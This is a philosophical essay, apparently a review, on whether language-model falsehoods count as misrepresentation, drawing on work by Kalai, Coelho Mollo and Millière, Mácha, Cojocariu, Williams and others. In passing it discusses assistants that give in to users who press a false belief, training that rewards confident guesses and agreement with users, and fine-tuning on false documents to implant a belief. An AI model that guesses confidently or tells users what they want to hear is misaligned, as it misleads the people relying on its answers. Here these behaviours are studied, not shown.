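According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), simulations by Miao and Kearns bear out Kalai and Vempala's prediction that hallucination varies with the share of facts that appear only once. But *Innovation* (2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's framework has no semantic notion of truth, since a "fact" is any statement that the source of the documents could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates, in this sense, if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia.

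On a forum where people only ever write that the earth is flat, that claim would therefore count as a fact, and a model that output "the earth is round" would be hallucinating. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the training text is true, so matching the text can't conflict with telling the truth. They class conspiracy theories in real training data as "garbage in, garbage out" and don't treat them formally. Their results therefore apply to the invention but not to the forum post or the false documents, where the difficulty is that the text conflicts with the truth.

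*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) drops the assumption of calibration, which forces a model to put probability on facts it has never seen, and instead derives hallucination from limited memory in a closed world. This matters for misrepresentation because a model short of memory might store a false claim in a way that it can't distinguish from a true one. That looks much more like a mistake of the model's own than spreading probability over 365 possible birthdays, which leaves the model with no view about the right date.

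### Grading that rewards a guess

Developers can use post-training to teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most of the tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess at the botanist's birthday then scores 1/365 on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing gives a higher expected score however unsure the model is. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

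They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and that a wrong answer should cost $t/(1-t)$ points. For somebody who is right with probability $c$, the expected score from answering is

$$c - (1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $c$ is above $t$. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and guessing the birthday scores about −2.99 on average.

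*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, revises the argument and includes an experiment that tested a simple remedy for guessing on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered the number of correct answers, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, a version of the remedy scored higher than the model alone at every penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy and would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

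The experiment shows that the scoring rule can change which system looks better. It doesn't show how much of today's hallucination is due to scoring, because Kalai and colleagues changed how they questioned finished models and did not train any models under the new rule. Other parts of post-training may also contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the point about guessing and adds that training on human feedback rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct.

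This sort of guessing also differs from predicting text. A student who writes down a date to avoid leaving a blank has no opinion about what anyone else would have written, and may know that the answer is a guess.

### When there is no next token to predict

During pretraining, the text has already been written, so there is always an actual next token to compare with the model's prediction. When a user asks an assistant a question, nobody has written the answer, so the output has nothing to match. We could still say that the model predicts what would have come next if the same words had appeared in its training data. This makes sense for the forum post, since we could collect new threads from the forum and compare. It makes less sense for the concession, where the assistant gives in after a user has pressed it over several turns, because the text so far is a conversation with the assistant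 itself and the next token is whichever one the software samples.

Post-training also changes what the model is optimised for. When developers train a model on example answers, they usually keep the cross-entropy loss, but the text to match is now text that somebody chose to show how an assistant should behave. Reinforcement learning replaces the loss with a score, or reward, for answers that the model itself generates. If $R(x)$ is the score for a text $x$, the two objectives are

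$$\text{pretraining: minimise } \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{people}}[-\ln p(x)] \qquad \text{reinforcement learning: maximise } \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{model}}[R(x)]$$

The first average is over what people wrote, and the second is over what the model writes. Suppose raters give "round" 1 point and "flat" 0. The best policy is to output "round" every time. On the forum, this policy would have an infinite cross-entropy loss, because it gives no probability to a word that 90% of the writers use. Real training doesn't go nearly that far, but it does make models less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

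Good prediction therefore doesn't excuse an assistant that answers a plain question by saying the earth is flat. Whether the answer is a success depends on what the assistant's developers rewarded. It fails if the raters preferred true answers. But if they preferred answers that agree with the user, telling a user who believes the earth is flat that it is flat succeeds by that standard, just as predicting "flat" did on the forum.

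### Does a text predictor represent only text?

Training rewards a base model only for prediction, which might suggest that the model can represent only text. Murray Shanahan made a similar argument in 2022, saying that a bare language model only models which words follow which, so its internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to whether those words are true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses the goal with the means of reaching it. An investor may care only about her returns, but she still has beliefs about companies because those beliefs help her make money.

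Natural selection shows the same thing. It favours traits only for their contribution to reproduction, yet gazelles represent lions, because those that failed to notice lions tended to die before having offspring. Shanahan's reasoning would imply that a gazelle represents only its own offspring. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training resembles selection in the relevant way, since it tends to retain weights that reduce error. They acknowledge that mutations are random while training computes which way to change each weight, but they don't think this difference affects whether training can produce representations. Which functions training gives to particular states is a separate question.

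The comparison shows that a system trained only to predict text doesn't necessarily represent only text, but it doesn't show that language models represent anything else. Grass reproduces very successfully without representing anything. Levinstein and Herrmann similarly concede that a creature sometimes does better by misperceiving what is at stake, and sometimes gains nothing from having beliefs at all. They regard whether language models have beliefs as a largely empirical question. A model's situation also differs from a gazelle's, because a gazelle that is wrong about a lion gets eaten whatever other gazelles think, while a base model that is wrong about the earth predicts worse only when the earth's shape affects what somebody writes.

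Tracking the truth can improve prediction, and this is the best reason to expect a predictor to do it. For example, you can't observe whether a coin is biased, but you can estimate its bias from past tosses and use that to predict later ones. Statisticians call such a hidden quantity a latent variable, and Levinstein and Herrmann think it would be fairly surprising if language models didn't use some. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained networks on sequences generated by hidden processes. The networks' activations came to have the geometry that theory predicts for an ideal observer's beliefs about the process. So training on prediction alone can make a network track something that never appears in its data. But the sequences contained no opinions about the hidden process, so the networks could not have tracked those instead.

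Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook, but a good model of what physicists say might help just as much. Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that can coincide with truth across a set of test sentences, such as "commonly believed" and "accepted by the scientific community". They raise this as a problem for methods that look for truth inside a model, but it also weakens the argument that predicting text well requires tracking truth. The shape of the earth is a particularly bad test of whether a model tracks truth, because nearly everybody outside a few forums says that the earth is round. An internal state that tracks the earth's shape and one that tracks what most people say about it would lead to the same predictions almost everywhere.

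Knowing people's opinions isn't enough to predict what they write when it depends on the world in ways that their opinions don't control. Suppose a flat-earther flies from Sydney to Santiago and posts how long the flight took. They will report about thirteen hours, although on the usual flat-earth map, with the North Pole in the middle, the cities are more than twice as far apart as they really are. A model that worked out distances on a globe would predict this better than one that went by the writer's beliefs. But a model could also have learned the flight time from airline timetables, without having any view about the earth's shape. A better test would be to predict the log of a yacht sailing between two small islands, on a route that nobody had described before. The model would have to use the islands' locations to work out the distance, and people's opinions about the earth's shape wouldn't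 help.

The same distinction matters for predicting fiction. If Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and Ben moves them while she is out, where she will look depends on her belief, and what she will find depends on where the keys are. A model could learn separate rules for what is said and found in each kind of story, logbook and argument, without representing how things are. That would take a great many rules, and it would be simpler to track one world and how each writer or character departs from it. Training may not find the simpler solution, because a large network has room for many special rules. Researchers have studied this question in models trained on board game moves.

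## What training makes a model's internal states represent

Suppose a network has an activation pattern that appears when a text discusses the shape of the earth and makes "flat" more probable as the next token. The pattern is wrong if it represents the earth, but it might be right if it represents the writer's opinion, what people in general believe, or only which words tend to follow which. Examining the activation values more closely won't settle what the pattern represents, because the values are the same in every case.

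Goldstein and Levinstein argue that LLMs represent the world, and they try to show this without first choosing a theory of content. They take five conditions from several theories: a model's activations must carry information about the world, affect its output, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. They find good evidence that LLMs meet all five. They treat a chatbot's beliefs and desires as a further question, because those require stable dispositions to act, and they consider the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive.

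Whether the flat-earth pattern is a misrepresentation, though, depends on what it represents. It might be a false representation of the earth on one theory and a true representation of the writer on another. On both theories the model would represent the world, since writers are part of it. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open what in the world LLMs represent.

### Whether a model has anything that could be true or false

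In *Language Without Propositions* (2026), Mácha argues that nothing in a current model could be wrong, because truth belongs to propositions, such as the proposition that Paris is the capital of France, and models represent meaning at the level of tokens. Mácha treats the training data as a separate problem. Nobody has reliably marked which sentences in it are true, and some falsehoods are more common than the truth. For example, the myth that humans use 10% of their brain appears in large text collections more often than the correct statement. On this view, cleaning up the data would not be enough, because a model trained only on true sentences could still lack any way of representing them as true.

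It follows that a model that invents a birthday is indifferent to the world rather than mistaken about it. Mácha compares such a model to Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it makes the right impression. But a bullshitter knows what truth is and could choose to tell it, and Mácha thinks a language model could not. If so, none of the five cases would be a misrepresentation, even the one with the false documents.

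It is doubtful that a model lacks propositions just because it processes tokens. Tokens are the network's inputs and outputs. A frog's brain takes in light and produces muscle movements, yet on teleosemantic theories a state in between can misrepresent a lead pellet. Goldstein and Levinstein look for truth conditions in a model's activations rather than its tokens. Mácha discusses David Chalmers's related proposal that propositions are located in a network's middle layers, but objects that it understates how common hallucination is.

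Hallucination is weak evidence against the view that models represent propositions. A program with a perfect database of propositions, but no entry for the botanist's birthday, would also make up a date if it had to complete the sentence. Mácha could reply that such a program could at least detect the missing entry and decline to answer. Developers can train assistants to decline too, but we would have to examine their activations to find out whether they decline because they detect a gap in what they know.

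### From text to the world

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), by the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, argues that a model trained only on text can represent things outside it. The title adapts Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem, the question of how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning that doesn't come from the people who interpret them. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that for an internal state to be about something, it must carry information about that thing and have the function of carrying it, because evolution, learning or training selected it for doing so. They stress that a system can have such states without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

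A model's activations can easily carry information about the world, because that information can reach them indirectly. People write about rain because they have seen it, so text about rain carries information about rain, and so do activations in a network trained on that text. People also rely on indirect sources for what they know about quarks and ancient cities, and most know the shape of the earth from teachers, books and photographs. A language model has only indirect sources, which Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge is a substantial difference from the biological case.

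The function is harder to establish. An activation pattern lasts only while the network processes a text, so training can't have selected the one that occurs today. Training changes the weights, and therefore the mechanisms that produce and use such patterns. Similarly, a honeybee's dance can direct other bees to flowers at a spot that no bee has ever danced about, because natural selection favoured the whole system that turns locations into dances. So the flat-earth pattern could represent something even if it never occurred in training, if the mechanism that produces it has the right function.

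Pretraining keeps mechanisms that help the network predict text. The philosopher Patrick Butlin concluded that this is the wrong kind of learning to give a model functions that involve the world. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) agrees, and considers text whose expressions have no relation to anything in the world. A model would plausibly still learn to predict and write such text. If training works just as well on that text, it is hard to see how it could give a mechanism a function such as registering rain.

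But this doesn't follow on a theory based on history. An animal could evolve the frog's visual system in a place where the small, dark, moving things were edible seeds on the wind. Its states would then be about seeds, but the frog's would still be about flies. Similarly, what a mechanism represents after training on our text depends on why it helped during that training, not on what it would represent after training on meaningless text.

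Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that mechanisms that track the world might help with prediction because the world has far fewer states than possible descriptions. It is therefore more efficient for a network to track the state and work out the descriptions from it. To predict the logs of voyages between 1,000 islands, for example, a model could store 499,500 distances, one for each pair. Or it could store two coordinates for each island, 2,000 numbers in all, and calculate the distances. If training favoured the coordinates because they match the islands' locations, their function would be to record those locations.

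They offer this argument tentatively, and mainly for restricted domains such as board games, where researchers have found internal states that track the board. The moves in a game determine where the pieces are, so a complete record of them can't be wrong about the board. But if every captain took distances from the same faulty chart, ships' logs would be wrong about the islands. The coordinates that best predicted the logs would then be the chart's, and pretraining would favour them over the true ones. That makes it hard to maintain that the coordinates have the function of matching the islands rather than the logs.

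Petersen's description of the forum post is therefore largely right for a base model. A pattern that registers the writer's opinion and makes "flat" more probable has done what pretraining favoured. If another mechanism in the model tracks the earth's shape, it may also be working correctly.

### Training for accuracy

Post-training can provide the standard that prediction lacks, and Coelho Mollo and Millière call this their most straightforward argument. Suppose developers show judges two answers to the same question and ask which is more accurate. Training then raises the probability of the answers the judges preferred and lowers that of the others. A mechanism that carries information about the question's subject leads to preferred answers more often, so training tends to keep or strengthen it. This training is supposed to penalize false answers because they are false, whereas pretraining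 rewards them whenever people write them.

A mechanism with this function doesn't have to work every time. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model can hallucinate and still have internal states that represent the world, just as a horse detector can mistake a cow for a horse.

Fine-tuning on the false documents is the best candidate for an error of this kind. Suppose accuracy training favoured a mechanism that supplies the properties of familiar objects, and somebody then fine-tunes the model on documents that describe the earth as flat. If this changes what the mechanism supplies for the earth, the flat-earth pattern is false, like the reading of a fuel gauge after somebody has bent the needle. But the pattern is also a success by the standard of the extra training, which is to match the documents. If the documents created a separate mechanism that only ever predicted them, only that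 standard applies. So before we can call the implanted fact a misrepresentation, we have to know whether the documents altered the original mechanism or created a new one.

When an assistant says the earth is flat while playing a role or giving in to a user, the words alone don't show that it represents the earth's shape wrongly. One mechanism may represent the earth as round while another, which training favoured for following instructions or pleasing users, produces the sentence. An invented birthday would be a misrepresentation if a mechanism for recalling facts produced 7 March without information about the real date, but not if the network left all 365 dates possible and the software picked one.

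*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* objects that fine-tuning is too minor to settle whether a model's states mean anything. Models already performed impressively without it, and that performance prompted the question, so it would be odd if the answer depended on a relatively marginal procedure. But the answer need not depend on what prompted the question. Fine-tuning could also give a model's states a new function while changing them only slightly. Feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly, and flight gave feathers a new function even where it changed them only slightly. Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do.

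Accuracy training may barely affect how a model handles facts that everybody knows. Suppose the pretrained model already answers "round" 999 times in 1,000. If developers sample two answers for judges to compare, the chance of getting one "round" and one "flat" is 2 × 0.999 × 0.001, or about 1 in 500. In every other pair, both answers give the same shape, so the judges' preferences can't select a mechanism for getting it right. If the model answered "flat" half the time, half the pairs would contain one of each answer. The argument from post-training is therefore stronger for topics that the pretrained model often got wrong. The argument probably applies to the earth's shape only if the model has a general mechanism for recalling facts, which accuracy training strengthened through other questions.

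### The earth or people's beliefs about it

People who rate a model's answers can only reward what they believe is accurate. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, concludes that a model's internal states at first represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings of answers. The paper adds that a system may not need states about the world to deal with it competently, at least where understanding is concerned.

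If the judges all believe the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, they will reward a model for repeating it. A mechanism that registers what people believe will then earn more reward than one that registers how brains work. When the judges are right, both mechanisms earn the same reward. So the reward always depends on the judges' beliefs, and matches the facts only when those beliefs are true. The frog's reward depends directly on the facts, because a frog that swallows a pellet goes hungry whatever anyone believes. This difference favours the ICML paper's conclusion under Millikan's test, which depends on what had to be true for the use of a state to succeed.

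If that conclusion is right, a model can be wrong about people without being wrong about the earth. If training on false documents leads a model to represent people as generally believing that the earth is flat, it misrepresents them, because most people believe the earth is round, but none of its states is about the earth itself. A model can also make this kind of error while saying something true. For example, it might say that we use our whole brain because it wrongly represents that as the common view among people who believe we use only 10% of it.

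A defender of Coelho Mollo and Millière could compare the judges to an inspector in a thermometer factory who keeps only the thermometers that agree with a reference instrument. If the reference reads two degrees high, so will every thermometer that passes. We would still say that these thermometers are wrong about the temperature, not that they are right about the reference, but only because people make thermometers to measure temperature. The developers of an assistant may likewise want it to be truthful. But if their wishes determine what its states represent, then whether it is in error again depends on somebody else's standard, just as the teacher's intentions decided what the animal had learned in Dretske's learning period.

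Some training rewards a model without relying on anyone's opinion of its output. For example, a computer can run a program the model has written and reward the model if the program passes a test. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems that take in images and control robots, in which training favours some states because they lead to actions that succeed in the physical world. Such training strengthens the case that states about software or about objects within a robot's reach have a function of their own. It does little to strengthen that case for a state about the shape of the earth, unless some task depends on that shape.

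### Borrowed contact

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that training is a genuine process of selection but denies that it connects a model's states to the world. Despite the 2023 date, the article came out in May 2026, as a reply to Coelho Mollo and Millière. A frog goes hungry when its detector goes wrong. In post-training, by contrast, the rater is the one in contact with the world, and she scores the model's answer by comparing it with her own beliefs. Cojocariu argues that the model's selection history therefore gets its connection to the world from the raters.

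Cojocariu also distinguishes being caused by things in the world from being coupled to them, which means changing when they change. The frog's detector switches off when the fly leaves. Fires are among the remote causes of a model's weights, since people who had seen fires wrote the training text, but nothing in the model changes when a fire goes out. Cojocariu imagines settlers on Mars with a model trained on Earth. The settlers' language soon changes, because "outside" now means a lethal vacuum. The model keeps suggesting they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' own writing.

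On this view, the model itself makes no error in any of the five cases. Any connection between the false sentence and the earth comes from the people who write and read text, and the model has only learned how they use words.

The Mars example can support the opposite conclusion, though. Advice to step outside for fresh air looks like a mistake about the surroundings, as it would if it came from a person who had woken up on Mars without knowing it. People often have false beliefs because nothing has updated them. Cojocariu could reply that the person once breathed fresh air and the model never did. But that reply requires past contact with what the belief is about, and most people learned the shape of the earth from others, not through contact of that kind.

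People have experience of balls and tables, which gives them a grasp of "round" and "flat" that a model trained on text lacks. Cojocariu considers this difference decisive, because a child encounters dogs before learning the word "dog", and no quantity of text can replace those encounters. On this view, adding a camera wouldn't help if the model still learned from large batches of data in parallel, without a history of its own encounters. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a camera isn't enough, but they don't require experience. Their reason is that the model's states also need the right history of selection.

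Cojocariu also goes further than demanding better teleosemantics, drawing on the view that animals without language engage with the world but have no representational content. If that view is right, the frog doesn't misrepresent the pellet either, so it can no longer serve as the standard example of an error without an interpreter.

### Structures that a model uses

A model might also represent things it has had no contact with in the way a map represents a city. A map can match a city whether or not the city currently affects it. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this idea to models trained on text. When researchers gave such models prompts that mentioned different colours, the similarities among the activations partly mirrored the similarities among the colours. But people's use of colour words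 also mirrors those similarities, so the activations might only match how people use the words.

Williams therefore requires two conditions beyond a structural match. First, the model's later computations must respond to the relations among its internal states. Brain cells may differ slightly in hue, and those differences may happen to match something in the environment, but they represent nothing because no process in the brain responds to them. Second, the model's success at its task must depend on how well the internal structure matches the external one. What counts as success depends on how developers trained the model.

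If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anybody heard about it, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would predict text as well as before. A purely pretrained model would therefore still be succeeding, but one that raters had trained to give true answers would have failed.

Even a model trained only to predict text might rely on real geography. To continue a text by somebody who is bad at geography, it might start from the correct capitals and then change them to the answers this writer would give. The sentence would be false even though the model's internal map was accurate and its prediction was good. With the forum post, the model could likewise represent the earth as round at an early step and adjust the output to suit the writer at a later one. But a pretrained model could also make these predictions using only a record of which names tend to occur together.

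Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model's internal structure matches real capitals or word statistics. The two may differ for Australia, which text may associate more strongly with Sydney than with Canberra. Researchers could adjust the model's activations towards each structure in turn and see which adjustment improves its performance more. Better performance means giving more probability to the text people write for a base model, and giving more accurate answers for a model that raters trained for truth.

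Chen and colleagues have done part of this by pushing two models' internal locations for cities away from the true coordinates, which made the models worse at naming the countries those cities are in. Williams points out that both models were purely pretrained, so Chen and colleagues should have scored them by the probability of the text, not by the truth. Chen and colleagues also did not test the rival explanation that the models use word statistics.

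The experiment needs a subject on which the world and the text differ. Text normally agrees with the world about the shape of the earth, but a model could be trained on documents that say the earth is flat. On Williams's account, this model would misrepresent the earth if its answers depended on a structure whose task was to match the real earth, and the documents had distorted that structure. But the account uses the history of training to determine what counts as success, so if the reward followed the judges' beliefs, the structure that explains the model's success may be the structure of those beliefs.

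### Verdicts on the five cases

The table shows whether each position implies, in each of the five cases, that the model misrepresents anything by its own standard. The verdicts are inferences from each position's premises, not claims its defenders make about these cases.

| Position | Forum post | Role | Concession | False documents | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction gives only functions within language (Butlin; *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*) | No | No | No | No | Not about the botanist, though it may predict badly |
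| Accuracy training gives functions that involve the world (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Probably not | No, if another state has the earth round | Only if the state about the earth changes | Yes, if the documents altered a mechanism selected for accuracy | Yes, if a state settles on the detail |
| Fine-tuned states are about human beliefs (*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*) | No, if it has the word statistics right | No | Only if it gets people's beliefs wrong | Yes, about people and not about the earth | Only if it attributes a belief that people lack |
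| Selection through text only borrows contact (Cojocariu) | No | No | No | No | No |
| Structures represent what they must match for success (Williams) | No, if the structure behind the sentence is accurate | No, if the structure behind the sentence is accurate | Only if the structure changes | Yes, if a structure used for true answers is distorted | Only if such a structure supplies the detail |
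| Models meet the conditions of several theories (Goldstein and Levinstein) | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Models have no propositions (Mácha) | No | No | No | No | No |

Several of these disagreements are about what happened in training. Developers could find out how often judges had to choose between true and false answers, and whether the judges checked the facts or relied on memory. Experiments on activations could show whether a base model uses real coordinates or word statistics, and whether false documents alter an existing mechanism or add a new one. The answers would settle some of the conditional verdicts in the rows for Coelho Mollo and Millière and for Williams.

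The other disagreements are about the theory of content. Cojocariu could accept every fact about training that Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on and still deny that the model's states are about the world, because they disagree about whether selection through other people's judgments is enough for that. Where the judges' beliefs matched the facts throughout training, training records can't show whether the resulting states are about the beliefs or the facts, so we need a theory of content to decide. Mácha's claim is partly about how models work, since researchers can look for states that behave like propositions. But they would first have to agree on what behaving like a proposition requires.

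## Whether the output is an assertion, and whose

If Mácha or Cojocariu is right, nothing inside a language model is ever wrong about the shape of the earth. But "the earth is flat" on a user's screen still looks like a false English sentence, and a sentence can be false without anyone making a mistake, as when a logic textbook uses "all fish can fly" as an example. We can therefore ask whether a model's output is false, and whether anybody has asserted it, without first settling what the model's activations represent.

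### Whether the sentence means anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's output "the earth is flat" has no literal meaning, and so isn't false. On their view, words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had certain intentions, and language models can't have those intentions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for requiring intentions with ambiguity. In their example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everybody else can see what it is, so her listeners take her to have said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, because she meant the animal. "The earth is flat" is ambiguous in the same way, since "earth" can also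 mean soil, and a gardener who has just raked a vegetable bed can say it truthfully. If only an intention can determine whether "earth" refers to the soil or the planet, and a model has no intentions, then the model's sentence is about neither.

The intentions they require need not be conscious. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and it is enough that her concept of the animal led her to speak. They argue that nothing in a language model could play this role. The software that prepares the text splits it into frequent strings of characters, not units of meaning, and "bat" gets the same code for both the animal and the equipment. The same kind of network could process amino acids or a fish's brain activity, and a language model is trained only to predict tokens.

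The point about codes holds only for the network's input, though. The layers take the surrounding text into account, so "bat" in a text about caves leads to different activations from "bat" in a text about cricket. These activations could function in some of the ways Sita's two concepts do, but the theories of internal content differ on whether they are about animals and cricket.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Jumbly Grindrod questions whether a speaker needs such intentions at all. Perhaps words first got their meanings from what people intended, but once a convention exists, others may be able to follow it without such an intention. Gareth Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who can meet the person named and add to what the community knows, from its consumers, who only pick up information already in circulation. Everyone who talks about Aristotle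 today is a consumer. Grindrod adapts this distinction, drops the intention that Evans required, and suggests that a language model is a consumer of every name it uses.

Millikan's theory of language goes further, because it explains a word's meaning by its history rather than by anything in the speaker's mind. People keep using declarative sentences because these often give hearers true beliefs, so giving hearers true beliefs is their function. If an ant's trail happens to spell "the earth is flat", it means nothing, because the history of those words played no part in producing it. But that history does help explain why a model outputs the same words. On this theory, the model's sentence can fail at its function by misleading a reader, even if every part of the network worked properly. The sentence still gets that function from human speakers and hearers.

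Grindrod leaves the problem of ambiguity unresolved. One suggestion is that later events can settle what a word referred to, so if the conversation turns to photographs from space, "earth" meant the planet. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say the reader settles it by pretending that a competent English speaker wrote the sentence. They call the result ersatz meaning, and describe hallucinations as sentences that are false on their most natural interpretation.

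### Libraries and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine the idea that a language model only passes on what people have written, as a library or a photocopier does. A photocopy of a flat-earth pamphlet is meaningful and false, but the copier has made no error. Models, however, also write sentences that nobody has written before. They imagine a program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with another from its data. If it outputs "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is new and false but still meaningful, because the program has copied the words and preserved the sentence's structure. They think language models do something similar on a larger scale, since whether a model's output is intelligible depends on whether its training text was.

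Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning but reject the comparison with language models. They imagine that the writers of the training data had spoken English\*, a language with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. The model would have learned the same weights and produced the same outputs, so they conclude that it is not sensitive to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make the same marks if the original were in English\*. And speakers of English\* would have understood the text, so the example changes its meaning but not its intelligibility.

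New names are a harder problem for the library view. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take the name to refer to Robespierre, but that reference can't have come from the training data if nobody there had used the name for him. They consider whether the raters, the developers, the user or the reader could supply the missing intention, and find difficulties with each. One difficulty with the user is that the name would seem to refer to Robespierre even if a random process had generated the prompt. The problem would disappear if the model itself had intentions, so they count such examples as some evidence that it does.

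They are also somewhat sympathetic to the view that the new names don't refer to anyone. Their example supports this view, because most of what GPT-4 wrote also fits Saint-Just, who sat on the same committee as Robespierre and was guillotined on the same day. A person who had Robespierre in mind would make a mistake by adding a fact that was true only of Saint-Just. If GPT-4 had neither man in mind, nothing determines whether adding that fact would be a mistake. An invented birthday doesn't raise this problem, as long as the botanist is real and her name already refers to her.

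### Whose words they are

A false sentence can be meaningful without being an assertion. To assert something is to put it forward as true and become answerable for it, which is why a phrasebook asserts none of its sentences. When we find a false sentence in a library book, we can look for the author who asserted it. Somebody on a flat-earth forum probably asserted that the earth is flat, but perhaps nobody before the assistant claimed that the botanist was born on 7 March. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) makes a similar point about philosophical conversations with chatbots. It reports that Google searches at the time did not find many of the more striking phrases, so if the words are not the model's own, it is unclear whose they are.

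Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) separates the bare model from the whole system around it. It at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs. But Shanahan thinks a simple chatbot can't use "true" and "false" in all the ways people do, because it doesn't inhabit the world they share. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) gives the example of a pot that may or may not be full of water, which a person can go and check but a simple chatbot can't. Speaking of beliefs requires less caution as developers add images, cameras and robot bodies.

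An assistant with web search falls somewhere in between, because it can look up the botanist but can't look into the pot. If it gives a date without searching, the user has grounds for complaint, much as they would with a librarian who answered from memory and got it wrong. That makes the answer more like an assertion and less like a line in a phrasebook, though it doesn't show that the assistant, rather than the company, is answerable for it.

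### When the character is wrong

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds suggest that we think of a chatbot as playing a part. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) argues that even if a chatbot doesn't literally have beliefs, we can describe it as role-playing something that does. On this view, the underlying network is a simulator that can produce many characters and need not be any of them. Schmidt (2023), in *You've never talked to a language model*, compares the network to a chess engine. Turning the board round mid-game confuses human players, but an engine can carry on from the other side. Likewise, the model has no side of its own in a conversation. The comparison suits base models best, since post-training concentrates on the assistant's side.

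So a character can be wrong when the network isn't. In *A Study in Scarlet*, Sherlock Holmes doesn't know that the earth goes round the sun, but Arthur Conan Doyle did. When a user asks an assistant to play a flat-earther, the flat-earther is wrong about the earth, but the assistant and the network need not be. The same is true of the forum post, where the character is a forum member.

But a user who asks for a botanist's birthday isn't asking for a character who gets it wrong. Conan Doyle also put Watson's war wound in his shoulder in one novel and in his leg in the next. Watson would know where he was shot, so the mistake is Conan Doyle's. The invented birthday is more like Watson's wound than Holmes's ignorance of astronomy, because the honest assistant that developers describe would either give the right date or admit to not knowing it. If the network is playing that assistant, it has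 played the part badly, and its own error is about what the character would say rather than when the botanist was born.

To find an error in a network's output, we have to identify the character it is playing by something other than that output. Otherwise, one could say that a network that invents a fact is perfectly playing an assistant who sometimes makes things up, since human writing contains plenty of people like that. We can describe a character to fit any output, so no network would ever make a mistake. This is the disjunction problem again, with "an assistant who is honest except about minor botanists" in place of "horse or cow at night". The user's instructions identify the character in the case of the role. For the invention, we could use either the developers' description or the behaviour that post-training rewarded, and these will disagree if the developers wanted honesty but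 rewarded guessing.

There may also be no fact about what a character thinks until the software generates the words. Shanahan and colleagues describe a game of twenty questions in which a chatbot claims to have thought of an object. If you regenerate its final answer, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers, so it never had one in mind. They describe the model as maintaining many possible characters at once and narrowing them down with each new piece of text. The character who thinks the botanist was born on 7 March may likewise appear only when the software picks that date.

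Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats the users as the ones engaged in make-believe. The chatbot's words mean something only within a game that users play, but they can still learn about the world from it. Similarly, we can find the Pole Star by looking for the tip of the Little Bear's tail, although there is no bear. Mallory also connects learning from chatbots with learning from scientific instruments. A false answer would then be like a bad reading, which can mislead whoever relies on it even though nobody has asserted anything.

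### Mistakes, lies and bullshit

If an assistant can make assertions, it could convey a falsehood to a reader through several kinds of assertion, which require different things of the speaker.

| | Must the sentence be false? | What must the speaker believe? | What must the speaker be trying to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False assertion | Yes | Nothing in particular | Put the sentence forward as true |
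| Sincere error | Yes | That it is true | Tell the truth |
| Lie | Usually | That it is false | Usually, make the hearer believe it |
| Bullshit | No | Nothing in particular | Achieve something for which its truth doesn't matter |

The word "usually" is needed because philosophers have long disagreed about what counts as lying. Some think you can lie by saying something you believe is false, even if it turns out to be true. Some think a witness can lie without hoping to deceive anybody, for example by denying what the whole court has just seen on film.

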